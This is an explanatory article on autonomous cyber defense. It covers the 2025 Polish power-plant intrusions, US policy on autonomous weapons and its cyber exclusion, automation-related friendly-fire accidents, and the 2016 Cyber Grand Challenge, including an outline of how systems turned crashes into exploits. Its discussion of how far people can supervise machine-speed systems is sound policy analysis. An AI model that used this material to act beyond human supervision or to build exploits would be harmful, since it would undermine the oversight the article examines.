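# Machine-speed autonomous cyber defense and the limits of human supervision

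## What is autonomous cyber defense?

Autonomous cyber defense is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on computers or networks without a person approving each one. These actions range from dropping a suspicious connection to repairing a flawed program while it is running. Simple forms are old and almost everywhere. A firewall, for example, filters traffic between networks and blocks some of it automatically. Governments now want to automate much more. In 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out plans for a "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agency wants this because attackers used to take weeks to scout a network and look for its flaws, and with AI they can do it in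 minutes.

How much of an attack really happens too fast for people is worth checking against a case.

### An attack on a Polish power plant

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, an intruder tried to wipe the computers of a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, traces the intrusion back to that spring.

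Between March and May 2025, an intruder logged in to a plant's jump host, a machine from which staff reach other machines, and then to the domain controller, the server that holds the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. The intruder took screenshots, listed running programs and browsed files, mostly on machines with "scada" in their names (SCADA systems supervise industrial equipment). About a month later, the plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors how programs behave on each machine, detected a probable attempt to steal passwords from memory. In July, the intruder copied the entire account database.

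Late in the year there was another intrusion, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that it was by the same intruder. The intruder entered through the VPN, the gateway for remote staff, using accounts protected only by a password. Some of those accounts held stored logins for the jump host, so the intruder could log in there too. The intruder scanned the network, copied the account database again and added a firewall rule that let all traffic through to one device. The rule had logging switched off and a name similar to that of an institution already in the settings.

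On the morning of 29 December, the intruder put a wiper, a program that destroys files, in a shared folder and used the network's own administration tools to run it on machine after machine. The wiper overwrote at most 4,096 scattered 16-byte pieces of each file, which ruins a file much faster than overwriting all of it. The antivirus software missed the wiper, but the EDR software detected it using canary files, decoys that set off an alarm as soon as a program starts to change them. The EDR software then stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running. A slightly altered version failed later the same day.

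The rescue was incomplete because the intruder also started a server from a bare-bones Linux image and overwrote parts of its disks. Security software installed on a machine's usual operating system does not run when the machine starts from a different one.

A defender could have acted at almost every step, for example by requiring a second login factor, investigating the password alarm in the spring, or noticing a firewall rule that nobody had ordered. These opportunities lasted days or months. Only the wiper moved too fast for a person to read an alert and go from machine to machine, and the defensive software acted alone at that step.

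A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse on the same day. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how the intruder crossed from a wind farm, over a private mobile network, to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The intruder then spent a week scouting. On the 29th, the intruder switched industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Because maintenance was under way, staff first blamed a contractor's engineers. They began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruder was still inside the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

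Someone reading the traffic logs a week earlier might have stopped this intrusion, so it is hard to call it a machine-speed problem. But the scanning happened on a Sunday, and the intruder first connected to the turbine plant's controllers on Christmas Day. Automation may be more useful here because it works through weekends and holidays than because it works in milliseconds.

### Flaws, patches and borrowed machines

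A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. NIST, the US standards agency, includes weak procedures as well as faulty code in its definition, so a default password counts. An exploit is a technique for getting past security, typically through a vulnerability. A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw.

The same attacker's 29 December attack on wind and solar farms shows how these interact. Many of the farms' controllers accepted new firmware, the built-in software of a device, from anyone who logged in under the default account. The attacker uploaded a corrupted version that made the controllers restart endlessly. The manufacturer, Hitachi, had added an optional check of the firmware's digital signature, but none of the farms had turned it on. Attackers could also bypass the check through a vulnerability. Hitachi had fixed that vulnerability in a newer version than any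 the farms were running, but installing it would not have changed the default password.

An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer or network, together with what the intruder does there. A botnet is a network of infected devices under one party's remote control. NCSC New Zealand's *About Botnets* notes that the owners often don't know their devices are infected. A defender who strikes back at the machine that seems to be attacking may therefore hit another victim. The Polish attacker worked partly through compromised servers and routers.

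### What a defender can do

Intrusion response is what a defender does after detecting an attack. The options below are ordered roughly from those that change nothing to those that affect other people's property.

The least a defender can do is monitor, using software that records events and raises alarms. If an alarm is a false positive, meaning there was no attack, an analyst loses some time.

Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems go a step further by blocking traffic. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an intrusion prevention system as software that monitors a network for signs of incidents and attempts to stop them. A false positive at this stage blocks legitimate traffic, such as a customer's or a colleague's.

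Isolation cuts a machine off from the network or disables a user's account. Stopping a single program, as the EDR software did in Poland, is a smaller form of isolation. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives a large-scale example, a power grid that may need to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds to keep failures from spreading. The paper adds that this isolation could disrupt neighboring systems.

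Patching running software changes the software the defender is trying to protect. Mayhem, the winner of a 2016 contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, found and patched flaws in its own software with no human help. Haataja (2024) recounts in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that Mayhem also decided which flaws to leave alone. Leaving a flaw unpatched could make sense because the contest also scored teams on keeping their software working and efficient, and a bad patch can break software or slow it down.

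A defender can also deceive the intruder with a decoy machine (a honeypot) or with false data planted to attract a thief (a honeytoken). Opinion is unsettled on who should authorize this. One paper, by Yazdinejad and colleagues, lists deception both among the responses that software may take by itself and among those that should trigger a referral to a person.

The last type of action is the counterstrike, or hack-back, which acts on a computer outside the defender's own network. Haataja finds nothing in international law that prevents a state from running autonomous defenses on its own systems, but legal difficulties arise when the effects reach another state.

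This order is based on where the software acts, which does not always match the harm it can do. A defender who blocks a wide range of addresses acts only on their own network but can still cut off strangers, and Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that automated blocking may affect outside operators before anyone has told them. Nearly every response beyond monitoring takes something away from someone, which may be why defenders have been slower than attackers to hand the work over to software. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

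### Playbooks and choices

Much of today's security automation follows playbooks, which are lists of if-then instructions that people wrote and approved beforehand. One instruction might be to stop a program if it starts changing canary files, and another might be to disable an account if it logs in from two continents within an hour.

Yazdinejad and colleagues mainly distinguish this from what they call "agentic" software, which has several permitted responses and picks one according to the situation. In their stylized example, software guarding a substation sees what look like malicious commands aimed at the protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. The software is allowed to isolate part of the network, reroute control traffic, block outside sources or set up decoys, and scores for confidence and risk determine whether it acts without waiting. It is not allowed to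 change the relays' own settings. They describe current systems as fast but rule-bound, with some newer ones adapting to context within tight limits, and they consider the full version to be at a conceptual or early stage.

Haataja uses a broader definition from the legal scholar Tim McFarland. Under it, a system is autonomous if it can behave as its operator wants, or reach goals the operator gave it earlier, "without needing to receive the necessary instructions from outside itself on an ongoing basis". The definition doesn't depend on the technique used, so it includes both a firewall with fixed rules and a system that learns.

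The two papers disagree about the firewall, and many other arguments about autonomous defense have the same cause. People who call it old and harmless tend to have firewalls in mind, while those who call it new and alarming are thinking of the substation. Autonomous cyber defense covers both, as long as no person approves each action. Haataja's remark that autonomy comes in degrees seems the right way to relate them. Britain's Cyber Shield would certainly combine different degrees. The components listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* include automated blocking of domains already known to be malicious, which a playbook can handle, and AI agents that discover and mitigate vulnerabilities by themselves, which probably requires more than a playbook.

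Both papers have people exercise control in advance. Haataja treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before they switch the system on. Yazdinejad and colleagues have people approve the design and its limits beforehand and leave individual responses to the software. People can foresee less with a chooser than with a playbook, because a playbook's author knows which action will follow which trigger, while whoever sets up a chooser knows only which actions the software can choose from. That person has to be willing to accept any of those actions, even when the software has misread the situation.

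### In, on and out of the loop

Even when people set controls in advance, their role can vary once the system is running. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and can stop the system. When people are out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can intervene.

Besides the need for speed, a defensive system may have to act without people because it cannot contact them. Haataja describes a 2019 design by a NATO research group for a defensive agent aboard military equipment such as a drone. In the scenario, malware has infected the drone and its communications are down, so the agent has to fight the malware alone.

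Official advice leans toward keeping people involved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and for destructive or irreversible steps in recovery, such as rolling back data. It also suggests using AI to run many playbooks at once, at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. The two recommendations are difficult to combine. Blocking an address changes the state of a firewall, and disabling an account changes the state of the account, so a literal reading would require human approval for almost every response. The agency presumably means something narrower, but it is hard to say how much narrower.

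The difference between having a human on the loop and out of the loop also depends on how fast the software acts. If it isolates a machine in milliseconds, the person watching can't stop that action, but they can reverse it or stop the next one. Whether this counts as supervision depends on how much harm is done before the person intervenes and whether that harm can be undone.

Militaries already use similar autonomy on warships, where defenses such as Aegis can fire on incoming missiles under loose human supervision because a missile leaves so little time to respond. Whether software that defends networks should have the same latitude depends on whether the speed of an attack justifies supervision that loose. It also depends on which actions still count as defense, in a range that runs from dropping a connection to entering another person's computer.

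## What exception do defenses like Aegis enjoy?

US policy on autonomous weapons normally requires senior Pentagon officials to approve a weapon that picks its own targets, once before development and again before use. Under the point-defense exception, supervised systems that intercept fast or massed attacks don't need this approval. The US Navy had automatic guns on its ships by 1980, decades before the Pentagon first wrote the exception down in 2012.

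### How the systems fire by themselves

Aegis is the combat system on most US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Its radar steers its beams electronically, so it can search the sky while following more than a hundred objects. For each object the system keeps a track, a running record of position, height, speed and heading. To try to identify the object, the ship sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code (identification friend or foe, or IFF), and the crew checks airline routes and reports from other ships.

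Aegis follows rules that the crew sets in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. One rule might cover any unidentified object that flies toward the ship above a certain speed and inside a certain distance. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the settings in *Army of None* (2018). In most, the software calculates the shot, but a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In one, Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at any tracked object that fits the active rules. The crew watches and can break off an engagement, and a key-operated switch blocks every launch until someone turns it. People exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they choose the rules and decide when a situation is dangerous enough for Auto-Special.

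Phalanx is a ship's last-resort defense, a rapid-fire 20 mm gun with radars on the same mount. The search radar picks up an object, and the computer checks whether it is coming toward the ship and moving fast enough to be a missile. If so, a second radar tracks the object and the gun opens fire. Because the radar follows the outgoing bullets as well as the target, the computer can correct the aim during the burst. Phalanx doesn't check identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Its range is about a mile, which a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers in a little over five seconds. The operator has a hold-fire button but hardly has time to use it on anything they weren't already watching. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx on a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

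Patriot defends bases, cities and troops on land. A small crew sits in a control station connected to a radar and several launchers. The software classifies radar tracks mainly by how they fly. A ballistic missile falls steeply at several times the speed of sound, an anti-radiation missile dives at the radar it homes in on, and an aircraft is slower and turns. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches by itself, and the operator's job is to stop mistaken launches. Crews have generally reserved automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond, and decided themselves whether to fire at aircraft.

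Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, calls automated air defenses the closest precedent for AI that makes its own judgments in war. He adds that they work only within narrow limits, using parameters a person set beforehand.

### What Directive 3000.09 waives

The exception is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive doesn't name Aegis, Phalanx or Patriot, but in automatic mode all three fit its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...".

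Paragraph 1.2.c requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. Paragraph 1.2.d(2) waives this review if operators supervise the system and it targets only materiel (equipment rather than people). The system must also be used for local defense against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which more threats arrive at once than people could handle one by one. It must protect either an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board, such as a ship.

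The rest of the directive still applies. Under paragraph 1.2.a, the design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when the weapon uses force. The system must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input. The program still needs ordinary procurement approval, and officials must document why they think the exception applies. To count as "operator-supervised", a weapon must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.

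"Appropriate" has no such precise meaning, and the directive does not require a human in the loop. It also does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, made that point to reporters when the 2023 version came out, according to Breaking Defense. The exception therefore only spares a program two rounds of approval.

The usual argument from speed therefore looks incomplete. An incoming missile leaves no time for a person to approve a shot, which is a reason to let the machine fire, but it doesn't affect whether three officials have time to review a file years earlier. There must be another reason to skip that review, presumably that these uses are familiar and that the limits on target and place keep the possible harm small.

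The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 partly because its own staff had misunderstood it. Lawfare reports that some leaders had read the senior review as a barrier to autonomous weapons in general. The revision also changed the exception, as a comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in point defense | Anything except humans | Materiel |
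| What the weapon protects | Crewed installations and platforms | The same; a separate item adds deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
| Location of the weapon | On board, for platforms | On board or elsewhere on a network; also elsewhere for installations |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | No senior review | No senior review |
| Cyber | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

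The change from "anything except humans" to "materiel" is probably smaller than it looks. An aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside, and neither version limits the exception to uncrewed targets.

Networked defense is a bigger change. In 2012, a ship's exempt weapon had to be on the ship. Since 2023, it can be elsewhere and rely on data from other units, which stretches the meaning of "local" and may put the supervisor far from both the weapon and the people it protects. The item for uncrewed vehicles also broadens the exception, because it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack.

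The item on non-lethal, non-kinetic force dates from 2012, when the directive gave some forms of electronic attack as an example, which would include jamming a radar. The item requires neither an operator's supervision nor a defensive purpose, although a separate directive on non-lethal weapons applies. Jamming is the closest thing to a cyber operation that the policy covers, and the rule for it is looser than the rule for shooting down a missile.

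### Cyber is outside the directive

Paragraph 1.1.b(1) of the 2023 text exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from the entire directive. The 2012 version excluded cyberspace systems "for cyberspace operations".

Directive 3000.09 exempts Aegis from the senior review but not from the requirements on human judgment, testing and operator control. Military software that isolates a hacked machine on its own is excluded from the directive, which therefore imposes none of these requirements on it, though other law and other Pentagon rules still apply. Giving US cyber defense the same latitude as Aegis would therefore leave it with less latitude under the directive than it has now.

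If a base jams an incoming drone's radio link, the item on non-lethal force applies, but if it breaks into the drone's software and makes it land, the cyber exclusion probably applies instead. The two actions might look much the same to the person at the console.

The directive gives no reason for the exclusion. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive*, published days after the 2012 version, attributed it to a need for speed and flexibility. According to the article, the military wanted to respond to threats in real time but lacked the specialists to do the work by hand, and the exclusion let its programmers automate more. The article cited Plan X, a program for managing cyber operations, whose solicitation included the question of how planners could mark actions for software to carry out "without operator monitoring". These reasons are the reporter's interpretation,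 and the article quotes no official in support of them. They also apply to offensive tools at least as much as to defensive ones.

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, gives a more mundane explanation in *Army of None*. Getting the Pentagon to approve a first policy on autonomy was already going to be hard, and including cyber would have brought in more offices and disputes, perhaps enough to block it. His account deserves more weight because he was there. If he is right, the drafters postponed the question of autonomous cyber operations rather than judging them safe. The 2023 revision left the question unresolved.

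### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue "an update" to Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. As of 5 December 2026, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have released the result. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

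NSPM-11 doesn't mention the cyber exclusion, but two of its provisions could affect cyber defense. It requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action. It also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which include military and classified networks. Both provisions would seem to cover an AI agent defending such a network. But corrective action can come after the damage, so the controllability requirement is weaker than the directive's requirement that operators be able to end an engagement in time.

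Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defense bill that would write the 2023 version of the directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This would presumably preserve the cyber exclusion, unless lawmakers changed the directive's scope. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In a letter about the directive's update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. Defensive systems face that risk too, because an enemy who knows their firing rules can try to make a friendly or civilian object fit them.

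The Pentagon is trying to get point defenses into service faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered reviewers to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected memo in November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Both memos concern permission to buy and deploy defenses, which can take months, rather than permission to fire.

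The remaining checks on exempt systems may be weaker in practice than on paper. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible had filled three of its ten positions as of February.

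### When defenses hit the wrong target

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria broad enough to cover many kinds of missile. The jet's IFF was probably not working. The battery was also missing part of its communications equipment, which had not yet arrived, and so had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Its operators had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. A person was in the loop, but mostly to confirm what the screen showed, a habit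 psychologists call automation bias.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In Scharre's account, the battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers in case it needed to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. The operators were on the loop, and the people who gave the order didn't know it would cause a launch.

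In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the system's IFF equipment, poor communication between units and largely automatic operation. Automatic mode is meant for the heavy missile raids that the designers had expected. But in 30 days, Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

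The deadliest case involved no automatic fire. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned that the aircraft might be a threat. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. They had also associated it with a military IFF code that probably came from another aircraft. The investigators blamed stress and the expectation of an attack. The crew had some reason to expect one, because a year earlier two Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors.

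The Vincennes case suggests that requiring a person's approval does little good if the person has only a few minutes and bad reports. It is weaker evidence for automation. Although the computer had the right altitude and the people got it wrong, Aegis hadn't identified the plane as an airliner, and whether Auto-Special would have spared it depends on which rules the same frightened crew would have activated.

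Phalanx has had accidents of a different kind. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

### What critics and governments accept

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include missile defenses, but it doesn't want to ban those. Its 2021 position calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants supervision that lets people intervene in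 time. A ship's defenses on the open sea can meet most of these requirements. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) quotes a more recent warning from the UN and the ICRC that describes a "moral red line" at the autonomous targeting of humans.

Human Rights Watch was warier in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and treated Phalanx and similar defenses as forerunners of them. The group saw less danger to civilians in stationary systems that shoot at munitions, but it doubted that people could supervise them effectively. Under the report's definition, a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter, and giving a supervisor five seconds to press a hold-fire button comes close to that.

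Governments that oppose broad restrictions often define the problem to exclude existing defenses. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, China defined autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. Phalanx can be switched off, so it would not qualify. Russia has argued that existing highly automated systems need no special category of restrictions. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the lack of an agreed definition is still a problem in the US debate. Missile defense itself is less contested than the definitions suggest, since hardly anyone is asking navies to stop using Phalanx.

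### Conditions that justify the exception

The directive's wording, the ICRC's limits and the accidents together suggest six conditions. None of them requires the target to be a missile, so they can also serve as a test for cyber defense.

1. There is no time for a person to approve each action. This has to be true when the system is running, and not only in the scenario its designers had in mind. Nine missiles in a month did not justify the way Patriot crews operated in 2003.

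2. The system acts within a bounded area and for a limited time. Phalanx has a physical bound, because its bullets go only so far. For a networked defense, people have to set the bound and enforce it.

3. The target belongs to a class of object that the system can recognize reliably. Few harmless things skim the sea toward a warship at 300 meters per second, whereas a descending jet can look like an anti-radiation missile. "Materiel" by itself is far too broad a class.

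4. A supervisor can stop the system before the harm becomes unacceptable. With Phalanx, this mostly means preventing the next burst or switching the gun off when friendly aircraft approach. The supervisor also has to know what mode the system is in, which the people directing the battery that killed White did not.

5. The effects stay confined to the incoming threat. A Phalanx that works properly destroys the missile and leaves whoever launched it alone. The directive does not list this among the terms of the exception. The explicit check that a design accounts for risks to "non-targets" is part of the senior review, which exempt systems skip. Moffett describes why aiming at objects isn't enough: in July 2026, a Russian drone trained to find fuel canisters went off course in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people.

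6. The system has passed realistic tests, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The tests also need ordinary friendly and civilian traffic in realistic numbers. A Patriot test with dozens of incoming missiles and an otherwise empty sky would have shown little about how the system would treat a Tornado on its way home.

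## What did the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge show?

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems spent about ten hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own, with no human help. More than 100 teams had entered the competition. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, which automatically finds software flaws, proves they exist and writes patches. The makers of the winning system, Mayhem, received $2 million.

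Mike Walker, who ran the program, called the final "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible", according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The machines found and fixed flaws within minutes, but five of the seven would probably have scored higher if they had never changed the software they were defending.

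### The rules

Contest authors wrote 82 small network programs for the final and planted at least one flaw in each. The finalists had never seen the programs and received them as binaries, the machine code a processor runs, without the source code that programmers write. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA created for the contest. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) points out that DECREE offered programs seven system calls (requests such as "send this data"), whereas Linux has more than 300. The network had no connection to the outside world.

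Each system ran its own copy of every program. The game had 96 rounds of at least five minutes, usually with 15 programs in play. In any round, a system could attack its rivals' copies with a proof of vulnerability, replace one of its own copies with a patched version, or install a filter on its network traffic. The organizers gave every patch to the other teams' systems, which could search it for remaining vulnerabilities.

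Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped design. For each program in each round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked and how much time and memory it used. Up to 5% of extra time or memory cost nothing.
- Security was 2 if no rival proved the program vulnerable in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
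- Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each of the six rivals that the system successfully attacked.

Replacing a program took it out of service for one round, and its availability for that round was zero. The organizers chose this rule to imitate real companies, which rarely tolerate downtime.

A system that never attacks its rivals earns 200 points a round for each program it leaves alone, or 100 if a rival breaks in. If the break-ins have already started, replacing the program loses the system 100 points during the round of downtime, and a perfect patch earns them back in the next round. If nobody is attacking, the replacement loses 200 points, and the system recovers them only if a rival would later have broken in for at least two rounds. A patch that lowers availability to 0.8 loses another 40 points in every round without an attack. A patch that breaks the program earns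 nothing, while a hacked program still earns 100 points.

### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, co-founder Brumley (2018) describes a loop of finding flaws, exploiting them, rewriting the program and deciding whether to use the result.

Mayhem looked for flaws partly by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones crash it. A good fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further. Fuzzing is fast but gets stuck at checks that few inputs pass. If a program continues only when four bytes of input match a certain value, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries.

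Symbolic execution can get past such a check. It treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, and records the condition the input must meet at each branch in the program. A solver then computes an input that reaches an unexplored branch. In the four-byte example, the solver can get the required value directly from the condition. But symbolic execution is slow, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with program size.

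Mayhem ran both fuzzing and symbolic execution and passed inputs between them. Fuzzing found 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but Brumley warns against using these figures to rank the two techniques, because the fuzzer often found a bug only after symbolic execution had brought it to the right part of the program.

To prove a vulnerability in the final, an attacker had to control which instruction the program would run next, along with one other value in the processor, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory. A crash alone did not count. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who built the rival system Mechanical Phish, give a simple example of how a system turns a crash into an exploit. A program reserves 20 bytes for a user's name, and the next four bytes in memory hold the address of the code to run afterwards. A longer name overwrites that address, and the program crashes.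 The system traces the crash symbolically and finds that bytes 21 to 24 of the input become the address. It then uses the solver to find an input with the attacker's code in the first 20 bytes and the location of that code in the last four.

Mayhem defended its own copies by rewriting the binary in two ways. Hardening, which didn't require a known flaw, added general safety checks throughout the program, such as a test that each jump lands somewhere permitted. Targeted patches added a check where Mayhem had found a particular bug. Mayhem then replayed test inputs on the original and each new version to see whether the program still behaved correctly and how much it had slowed down.

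The last step was deciding whether to field a patch. Brumley says that if a patch added 5% overhead, the original buggy program could be the better choice unless an attack seemed likely. Mayhem estimated that likelihood partly from crashes in its own copies of the program and from how easily it had found the flaw. Alex Rebert, the team's captain, said on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, which ForAllSecure produces, that other systems would also find a bug that Mayhem had found in two seconds. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent rivals the crashing input anyway, because the team hoped their systems would field a useless patch to be safe.

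### What the machines found and fixed

The seven systems together proved 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 and Mayhem 11. Every program had a planted flaw, so at least 62 flaws went unproved. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but failed to turn most of them into exploits, partly because of bugs in its own code.

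Some of the programs recreated famous flaws. SQL Slammer, a worm that spread through a Microsoft database product in 2003, hit 75,000 computers in under ten minutes. Heartbleed, which let attackers read the memory of secure web servers, went undiscovered for more than two years until 2014. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that six of the seven systems patched the Slammer flaw and six patched Heartbleed, in minutes. Six also proved the Slammer flaw existed, but only one did so for Heartbleed, so most of the Heartbleed patches were probably general hardening. TechBeacon reports that only Mechanical Phish found the third recreated flaw, which came from the mail program sendmail. In *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017), Jack Davidson, whose University of Virginia group built the runner-up Xandra with the company GrammaTech, puts the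 time to find and patch such flaws at under five minutes for all three.

Five minutes is very fast for writing a patch, but Slammer spread because many companies hadn't installed the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier. Heartbleed is a better argument for the machines, because nobody knew the flaw existed.

The systems could also respond to each other. Wiens (2017), who analyzed the contest data, describes one exchange in *DARPA CGC Recap*. The attacker exploited a memory flaw with code that disguised which secret bytes it was stealing. The defender installed a patch that kept the program from running code in that part of memory. The attacker then built a new exploit from fragments of the program's own code, which got past the patch but sent the address of the secret bytes undisguised. The defender added a filter that blocked traffic containing the start of that address, and the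 attack stopped working. The whole exchange took less time than a very good human hacker would have needed for the first exploit. Wiens cautions that nobody knows why the two systems acted as they did. Some of the teams he asked couldn't explain their own machines' behavior, because the machines had kept too few logs or because it was hard to trace which component had started an action.

The patches held up well. Davidson counts a single round in which a rival got past Xandra's defenses on one program, and Price and colleagues found no case of a rival exploiting a flaw accidentally introduced by a patch. The second finding is weaker than it sounds because teams had booby-trapped their patches to crash or stall analysis software. Team Shellphish therefore didn't risk running its heavier tools on rivals' patches, and it knows of no team that did.

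### What the patches cost

Davidson's slides divide each system's "defensive gains" between programs that no competitor ever proved vulnerable and programs that at least one did. Davidson doesn't state the baseline for these gains, but it is almost certainly the score from leaving the programs alone. Mayhem, which patched only ten programs, lost almost nothing on those never proved vulnerable. The slides also show a net loss of 12,146 points for Mechanical Phish, close to the 12,613 that Team Shellphish separately calculated they would have gained by never patching.

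| System | Final score | Programs never proved vulnerable | Programs proved vulnerable | Net effect of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
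| Crspy | 236,248 | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

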